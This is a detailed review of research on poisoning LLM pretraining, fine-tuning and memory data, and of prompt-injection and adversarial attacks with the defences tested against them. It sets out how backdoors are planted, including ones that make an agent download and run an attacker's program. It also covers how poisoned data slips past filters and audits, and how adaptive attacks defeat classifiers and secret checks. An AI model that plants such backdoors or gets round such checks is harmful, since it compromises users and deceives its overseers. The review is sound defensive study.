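*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest.

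They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for fluent prose and high for random words. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create a working backdoor, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The researchers repeated each combination three times and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

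The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

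The study did not test whether these backdoors survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. In its account of the work, Anthropic says earlier researchers had found it harder to plant harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, than gibberish. It also argues that getting any text into the dataset is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

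### Backdoors in agents that run commands

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the two open questions of whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour and whether that behaviour would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that performs tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

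The attacker could add documents to the pretraining text but had no access afterwards. The later training stages all used clean data. Those stages were fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can check.

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company might type one in a normal request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the agent was deployed.

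| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates come from models whose training text contained 0.1% poison. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. This measure is relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users and needs to compromise only one, but it does not give the risk of a single request. If every try on every prompt carried the same risk, 92.7% over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. If some prompts are riskier than others, the average risk per try must be higher than these estimates.

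The form of the poisoned documents strongly affected the results. The table shows results for documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a software manual or a record of a code change might. Documents that imitated conversations with an obedient assistant reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0% with the rare characters at 4 billion parameters. Prose about server maintenance is also much harder for filters to recognise as an attack than imitated conversations are.

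Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command in 92.0% of tries after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before fine-tuning because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries when no trigger was present.

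### Three attacks with about half a million poisoned tokens

The 92.7% rate required 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times the 416,000 used in the gibberish attack (0.00016% of 260 billion). Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare characters. When they used 2,500 poisoned documents, or 500,000 tokens (0.0005%), which is close to the gibberish attack's budget, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts.

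A third study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), allows a similar comparison. Its poison consisted of short exchanges that praised one brand over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, was about 520,000 tokens.

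| Study | Model size | Poisoned tokens | Intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 420,000 | Gibberish after a trigger | Perplexity up by more than 200, before any later training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 500,000 | Malicious command after a trigger | At least one success in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, after clean later training |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | Preference for a brand | Up 11.2 percentage points, but only 2.3 after clean fine-tuning |

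The poisoning budgets are almost equal, but the results are hardly comparable. To produce gibberish, a model only has to become incoherent, whereas the agent has to reproduce an exact command in a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned data. An average rise in perplexity also cannot be converted into a share of prompts. Finally, Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before the kind of training that might have weakened it.

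The 1.4% figure is uncertain because it represents about 14 of 1,000 prompts from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poisoned data reached only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test the file path, the more effective trigger, at these low poisoning rates. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents always changed together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

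The studies found opposite effects of model size. Larger agents kept the malicious command better through clean training, but larger models lost more of the brand preference. Graf and colleagues' smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift after fine-tuning, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Perhaps training on ordinary conversations corrects a mild opinion but doesn't affect a rule about a rare situation. Neither trend is a safe guide to today's leading models, which are far larger than any model in these experiments.

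### Phantom Transfer, where the percentage matters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied poisoned training data with no suspicious content. They instructed a language model to favour a particular subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while writing brief answers to everyday requests. Software then removed any answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers were mostly bland and looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers.

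Models fine-tuned on this data still picked up the preference. Even after the researchers had removed a random tenth of each dataset, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named them. The effect also passed between models from different companies, which earlier attacks of this type had failed to achieve.

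None of eleven data-level defences stopped the attack consistently, though one of them, random removal, was a control. The attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. In a test on one model, poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, both 40%.

Draganov and colleagues' finding seems to contradict the 250-document result. The stage of training cannot explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in fine-tuning too. A more likely explanation is that clean examples counteract a general preference but not a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger almost never occurs in clean data, so adding clean documents does not contradict what the model has learned about it. A general preference has no trigger, so every clean answer pulls the model back towards its normal behaviour.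 This explanation fits both studies, but no experiment has tested it directly, and Draganov and colleagues compared only two dataset sizes for a single preference.

In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. This could happen to a company that buys a whole dataset from one supplier or generates it with a compromised model, but it is very unlikely with text from the entire web. It also makes the test unusually hard for a filter. Removing nine tenths of the examples would leave a smaller dataset that is still 100% poisoned, and the attack depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. One experiment mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. It planted a preference for Catholicism that appeared mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and this backdoor also survived filtering and paraphrasing.

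### Source control and provenance

A developer can try to keep poisoned data out by controlling which sources contribute to the training data, recording where the data came from, and giving less weight to text that strangers can edit. These studies examined how poisoned data gets in, and none compared models trained with and without such controls.

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment under a web page ends up in training data. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. They put poisoned comments into stored copies of such pages to avoid harming real sites. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed an open developer's filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, the estimated share of all pages where a poisoned comment would reach training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's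 share of documents in one large open corpus.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus, which could be done with automated commenting. But the comparison with the gibberish study favors the attacker, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. Many sites also block automated comments in ways that a stored copy does not show.

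Poisoned web pages have already entered public data used to train AI models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of tools that people use against AI companies' web crawlers. Some of these tools trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and others serve text and code with deliberate mistakes. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three sites serving such output, and one page had reached FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. Nobody has shown that these pages changed a model's behaviour.

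Graf and colleagues recommend removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new material. Removing comments seems to sacrifice little, since only a small minority of pages has them, but its effect on model quality needs to be tested. Provenance records also let a developer delete everything from a source that turns out to be hostile, including documents that no filter could recognise as harmful. They do not help against a trusted supplier whose data is bad from the start, as in Phantom Transfer, until somebody discovers the problem.

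### Outlier filters and how little they may miss

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect, but their usual filters check form rather than truth or intent. Zhang and colleagues ran the output of a data-poisoning service through a public filtering system for code. The system accepted 93.6% of the poisoned samples, compared with 95.0% of real code, although 66.5% of the poisoned samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A trivial punctuation change raised the acceptance rate of the crawler traps' generated text from 16.4% to 91.9%.

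Outlier filters look for examples that differ from the rest of the data in ways an attack is likely to cause. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for pairs of images and captions. The filter checks, for instance, whether a phrase recurs under unrelated pictures, or whether an image resembles one group of examples while its caption resembles another. It ranks all examples on six such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on the filtered data.

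Whether 98.4% is enough depends on how much poison the attacker has managed to insert. The table takes 100 documents as harmless, since that number failed in the gibberish study:

| Poisoned documents inserted | Left by a filter that catches 98.4% | Share the filter may miss if no more than 100 are to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | 40% |
| 5,000 | 80 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 320 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 0.1% |

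A mediocre filter would defeat an attacker who inserts exactly 250 poisoned documents, but attackers can easily generate more. Against 100,000 documents, the filter must catch 99.9% without removing too many clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, a filter as accurate as TraceGuard would remove 246 of the poisoned documents along with 54 million clean ones. Only about one in 220,000 of the removed documents would be poisoned, so people could not usefully check them by hand.

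An average rate also hides the fact that a filter usually misses some attacks more than others. If it does not recognise an attack's design, it may let nearly all the poisoned data of that design through. Li and colleagues found that their filter fails against some attackers who know how it works, and that it removes clean data even when the corpus contains no poison. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, four older outlier methods made little difference. After filtering, GPT-4.1 mini still named the favoured subject in 30% to 82% of answers.

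Imperfect filters may still be worth having against more demanding attacks. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, but their figures for the rare-character trigger are more encouraging. As they lowered the poison rate across runs, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time at 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents. Catching 99.5% of those would leave 2,500, and with that many the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time. An agent that runs an attacker's program for 1.4% of triggered prompts is still unacceptable, but it is a much less useful target.

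### Language models as filters

A language model can read every training example and judge whether it looks like an attack. This works well against crude attacks. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, an AI judge caught every example in a known backdoor dataset whose trigger word was conspicuous, and so did a simple comparison of word frequencies.

Against Phantom Transfer, the judge caught at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples without any information about the attack. With an exact description of the attack and the subject to look for, it caught at most 5.8%. A word-frequency filter tuned with a clean copy of the dataset reached 5.4%. The ordinary versions of the frequency filter and the judge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, respectively, so they barely distinguished poisoned answers from clean ones.

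The researchers even trained a classifier on examples of the poison for all four subjects, which no real defender would have. The classifier completely stopped the preference for Stalin, but GPT-4.1 mini still named the other three subjects in 34% to 56% of answers.

Instead of rejecting examples, a model can rewrite them to try to remove the hidden signal while keeping the meaning. This seems to help more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the benefit marginal. For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four subjects, for example from 78% to 24% for Reagan. But it raised the rate for the United Kingdom from 36% to 52%, and single training runs vary, so a developer could not rely on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting pretraining text removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. A good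 paraphrase would be expected to preserve false claims because they are part of the text's meaning.

### Defensive poisoning

A developer who cannot find the poison can try to make it harmless during training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, do this by planting backdoors of their own. They add four made-up triggers to the fine-tuning data, each paired with a meaningless string of words and placed in 1% of the examples. The model learns these triggers together with the attacker's, and measurements of its internal activity suggest that it comes to represent both in partly the same way.

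The second step uses 128 clean examples, few enough for people to check by hand. The developer inserts the four known triggers into these examples and trains the model to give the normal answer instead of the meaningless one. Because the representations overlap, this training also weakens the model's response to the attacker's trigger, which the developer has never seen.

Kim and Lee tested the method on attacks that made a model abusive or made it refuse every request. The triggers were a rare word fragment, an inserted sentence, a grammatical pattern and a writing style. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method cut the attacks' success rates from between 36% and 96% of test cases to at most 3.7%. Further training on the 128 clean examples alone was much less effective, and the inserted sentence still triggered the attack in 69% to 91% of cases.

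Answer quality drops noticeably. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 90% of ordinary requests properly when trained on clean data, and 77% to 89% after an attack and the defence. The method is also sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. On a smaller model, two or four triggers kept the success rate of the abusive attacks below 2%, but with six it ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A developer who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot directly test whether the chosen number has worked.

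Each of these attacks poisoned 20% of the fine-tuning data, roughly 10,000 examples, and used a single trigger. The results do not show that defensive poisoning would remove a backdoor planted before fine-tuning, such as the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' pretraining text.

### Audits after training

A customer who receives a finished model often has no training data to filter and can only examine the model. Ordinary performance tests don't reveal backdoors, as the agents with hidden commands show. An audit has to search for the bad behaviour, but cryptographic proofs establish that no search can find every possible backdoor.

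In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with its base model to find poison that affects one type of task without a special trigger phrase. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever somebody asks for a short poem. The audit first gives both models the same texts from 141 types of task and finds the three types on which their next-token predictions differ most. It then collects 90 answers per task from each model and searches for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

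The main test used 108 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit correctly identified the target task for 56 of them. In 53 models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task, and the audit identified the task for 45 of these. The audit also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

These are good results for an auditor who knows neither the affected task nor the planted words. But the audit missed most attacks below the 60% line, and these weaker attacks can still do damage. The auditor also needs the base model and a list of tasks that includes the affected one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A longer list is more likely to include the affected task, but checking answers on all 141 tasks raised false alarms for 21 of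 the 30 clean models. A backdoor with a trigger phrase would probably not activate during the audit, since none of the prompts would contain the phrase.

Draganov and colleagues ran into that problem. They had an AI judge read models' answers to direct questions, such as what their favourite things were. The judge flagged something odd in 100% of tests on models with a constant preference, but also in 30% of tests on clean models. It did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger. An automated auditing program that holds long, probing conversations with a model barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

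### Poisoned memory

An attacker can also corrupt what an agent stores after training. Many agents keep a searchable memory of earlier conversations and documents, and software gives the model the entries that best match each new question. A false entry can therefore mislead the agent months after the attacker planted it, without any change to the model.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the damage false memories caused in Aegis, an open-source memory system from the author's own company. The test used 120 questions whose answers were in long chat histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer, for example that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of all memories. They contained no hidden instructions, and nobody adjusted them to get past the defences.

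| Condition | Correct answers | Share of the original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, ranking ignores where memories came from | 30.0% | 35% |
| Poisoned, ranking gives sources the standard weight | 31.7% | 37% |
| Poisoned, ranking gives sources a higher weight | 47.5% | 56% |

As with backdoors, the small percentage of poison is misleading. The system retrieves only 15 memories per question, and the three false ones were usually among them, so poison usually made up 20% of the memories the model read. Adding thousands of memories about other subjects would not have lowered that share.

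Aegis checks every new memory with a series of filters for sensitive data and malicious instructions. In a separate test, these filters caught 83% of prompt injections hidden in outside content, but they rejected none of the 360 false memories. A better filter of the same type would not help much, because nothing in the sentence "You have 15 playlists" shows that it is false. If a filter had access to the correct number, the memory would be unnecessary.

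The second defence uses provenance. Each memory carries a trust value based on how it arrived, 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. The system ranks memories mainly by the sum

w_s × similarity + w_t × trust,

where similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. An outside memory therefore ranks above one of the user's own if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the standard weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, that margin is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

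Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which widened the margin to 0.544. A false memory ranked first for 2% of questions, down from 87% with the standard weights. But the new weights penalise true outside memories just as heavily. In a further test without an attack, the memories containing the right answers came from outside sources. Accuracy was 85.8% when the ranking ignored trust. It fell to 4.2% with the higher weight because the system no longer retrieved the answers. It usually responded that it did not know, which is at least safer than a confident mistake.

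That test was an extreme case, but a law office's email assistant might come close to it. Much of what the assistant needs to remember comes from clients, courts and other firms, and a strong preference for internal sources would hide it. The higher weight worked better in another test, where most outside memories were harmless and irrelevant to the questions. It raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%, though part of that gain came from removing irrelevant material, which would have helped even without an attack.

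Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved memories may come from outside, instead of penalising each one. This quota would keep some outside evidence available without letting it fill the whole list, but Karunanidhi has not yet built or tested it. It would also depend on correct labels for where each memory came from. An agent that summarises a stranger's document and saves the summary as its own note could turn an untrusted claim into a trusted one.

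## Experiments on adversarial inputs and the defences against them

An attacker who cannot access a model's training data or memory can still manipulate its inputs once it is deployed. Researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade, and on language models for a few years. In both fields, they have repeatedly published defences that stopped nearly every attack when first tested but very few when tested again.

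### How tiny changes add up

Consider a linear model with 10,000 inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.03. Each change moves the score by only 0.0003, but they all push the same way, so together they move it by

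10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift in the score from −1 to 2 raises the probability from 27% to 88%. Each pixel has changed by about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

Random noise of the same size, which moves each input up or down by 0.03, mostly cancels out and typically changes the score by about 0.03, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. A classifier can therefore work well on noisy images from a poor camera and still fail against an attacker. The attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger for more detailed images. The attacker's whole change has a Euclidean length of 3, well beyond the certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier example of randomized smoothing.

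Deep networks are nonlinear, but they often behave almost linearly close to any one image. An attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to mislead it. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain that language models which accept images often inherit this weakness from their image encoder, the component that converts pixels into numbers for the rest of the model. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they tabulated, 58 involved images or video.

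### Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Its objective is

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong its output is), and E is the average over training examples x with correct answers y. δ is the attacker's change, which may not alter any single input by more than ε.

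The inner step searches for the permitted change to each training example that maximises the loss. No practical method finds the exact worst case for a large network, so the search follows the gradient of the loss for a few small steps and trims any change that exceeds ε. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on these altered examples. The inner and outer steps alternate throughout training, so the attacks keep changing as the model improves. With ten gradient steps per example, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

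Adversarial training must keep searching for new attacks as the model trains. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of precomputed attacks quickly failed against new ones, while training with a continuing search gave meaningful robustness. That robustness covers only the kind of change used in the search, so training against small changes to every pixel does not ensure robustness to a sticker on a stop sign.

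Making a model robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, +1 and −1. One strong input, which is always +1 or −1, matches the correct answer 90% of the time. Another 10,000 weak inputs each average 0.02 in the direction of the correct answer, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages 200 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.03 can change that average from 200 to −100. A model that uses only the strong input resists this attack, but it is correct only 90% of the time.

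| Model relies on | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy when every input can shift by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 weak inputs | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| The strong input | 90% | 90% |

Adversarial training would make the model rely more on the strong input, but would lower its accuracy on ordinary cases by 7.7 percentage points. More training data would not prevent this loss, because the attacker can always reverse a signal weaker than ε. How much accuracy a real classifier loses depends on how much of the useful information in its images is that weak.

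### How defences for language models work

Text has no obvious equivalent of ε. Searching for the worst wording is also much slower than searching for the worst pixels. One widely used automated attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. Running it for every training example would take an enormous amount of compute, so developers have mostly tried methods that need less.

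The easiest defence is to change the prompt, as spotlighting does by marking outside text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, uses software to find a prompt that makes the model refuse a set of known harmful requests.

Developers can also train the model against attacks. A training example for an email assistant might pair a message containing planted instructions with a response that ignores them and does what the user asked. StruQ and MetaSecAlign use this approach against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers uses a similar one against jailbreaks.

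A classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack. An operator can add one without retraining the main model. Someone has to set the threshold for blocking, and a stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate text.

Some defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign that the model is following instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it.

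### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested twelve defences of these kinds. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them. The earlier tests had used either old attacks from a fixed list or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence.

The new study used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal workings to decide how to change a text. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes attacks and learns from their scores. Search methods keep the most promising attacks and vary them. For human attacks, the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the automated attack that seemed most promising and checked the successes by hand. In the table, a test case counts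 as a success if any attempt got through.

| Approach | Defence | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training against attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training against attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training against attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
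| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

In static tests, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table does not rank them.

Many of the successful injections presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, so reminding the model of the task did not help. Others looked like routine office notices, which a classifier could not block without also blocking much real correspondence.

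The automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of the scenarios, while each scenario in that subset had at least one human participant who succeeded. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it gives little indication of how good a typical person is at the task.

The attackers had some unrealistic advantages: a lot of computing power and, in the search against the classifiers, access to each classifier's confidence score, which an ordinary criminal rarely has. But even without any information about how MELON works, the search beat it in 76% of cases, so secrecy did not help much. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break, so their results don't show how much work a defence adds for an attacker.

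### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) applied adaptive testing to agents that browse websites. The benchmark has 360 test pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up with an innocent-looking notice and a button, and the screenshot does not reveal where the button leads. An attack succeeds if the agent types into a false sign-in page, grants a permission or requests a harmful file before the defence intervenes.

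One type of agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. A language model acted as the adaptive attacker. It had a description of each defence and could test up to ten versions of a page against the defended agent. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times and counted successes over all 540 runs per defence. On average, attacks succeeded in 91.9% of runs against the screenshot-only agent across 10 defence configurations, and in 92.0% against the agent that also received the list across 11 configurations.

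Those averages say less about adaptation than they seem to. The original, fixed pages already succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs against agents with no defence at all, and 16 of the 21 configurations did nothing useful against them. Adaptation mattered mainly where a defence had been working:

| Defence | What the agent sees | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which mostly checks how complex the image is | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
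| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| ICD, which adds examples of cautious reasoning to the prompt | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Average of all configurations | Screenshots only | 78.2% | 91.9% |
| Average of all configurations | Screenshots and page elements | 81.4% | 92.0% |

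Several of the defences had cut the success rate of an older set of pop-ups, which openly stated the malicious task, to nearly zero. They seem to have detected the style of those older attacks rather than the danger they posed.

The agent in these tests was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and nine in ten attacks on it succeeded when it was undefended, so the rates do not carry over to leading models. The transfer of attacks between models is a more general concern. Pages that had worked against the small model also worked without changes against two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one agent and use it against another.

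### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025) contains a chart of how often prompt-injection attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the figures for Opus 4.5 as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%, the lowest in the chart. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8%.

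According to Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), the attempts came from a collection that the security company Gray Swan gathered in a public competition, keeping attacks that worked on several models. This is a static test, even though expert attackers wrote the attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the three figures to adaptive attacks on coding agents, but the system card reports that test separately. In that test, the success rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200 when the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting).

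If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − 0.953^k, or 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate was close to this after ten attempts (33.6%) but far lower after a hundred (63.0%).

The gap means that attempts do not all have the same, independent chance of success. Some targets are much harder than others, and an attack that resembles a failed one will probably fail too. Suppose 63% of the test scenarios were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success per attempt, and the other 37% were immune. The success rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. Real scenarios surely do not divide so neatly, but a pattern like this would matter a great deal to an operator. An assistant doing a vulnerable task would almost certainly fail within a hundred attempts, while one doing another task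 might withstand all of them, so the average success rate would describe neither. Even the "immune" scenarios would have resisted only this collection of attacks, and a new idea could still get through.

The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of newer models

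Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks from its competitions, according to the system card Anthropic published in September 2026, two months before the model's successor, Fable 5.2. The attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

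The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on five successes in 7,124 runs. They fit the formula for independent attempts well, which would give about a 7% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but with so few successes this is only a rough guess.

This is a big improvement on 33.6% after ten attempts, but its exact size is unknown because the benchmark has changed. Even two versions of the same benchmark can give quite different results. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quoted July figures for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. In September, the same model's figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed how it ran the test.

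The results are very different when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan also trains an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. The table shows the results for the newest and strongest version. Probes are an extra safeguard that inspects what an agent's tools return, such as the contents of a file, before the model acts on it.

| Model | Fixed attacks, success within 15 attempts | Adaptive attacker, share of attempts without probes | Adaptive attacker, share of attempts with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
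|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |

Neither column measures the risk to a working law office, because most real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two kinds tested. The fixed attacks represent someone who reuses attacks that have worked elsewhere. The adaptive attacker has trained on the exact tasks it will face, which Anthropic calls a highly permissive threat model. An operator who saw only the fixed-attack column would badly underestimate what a well-prepared opponent could do.

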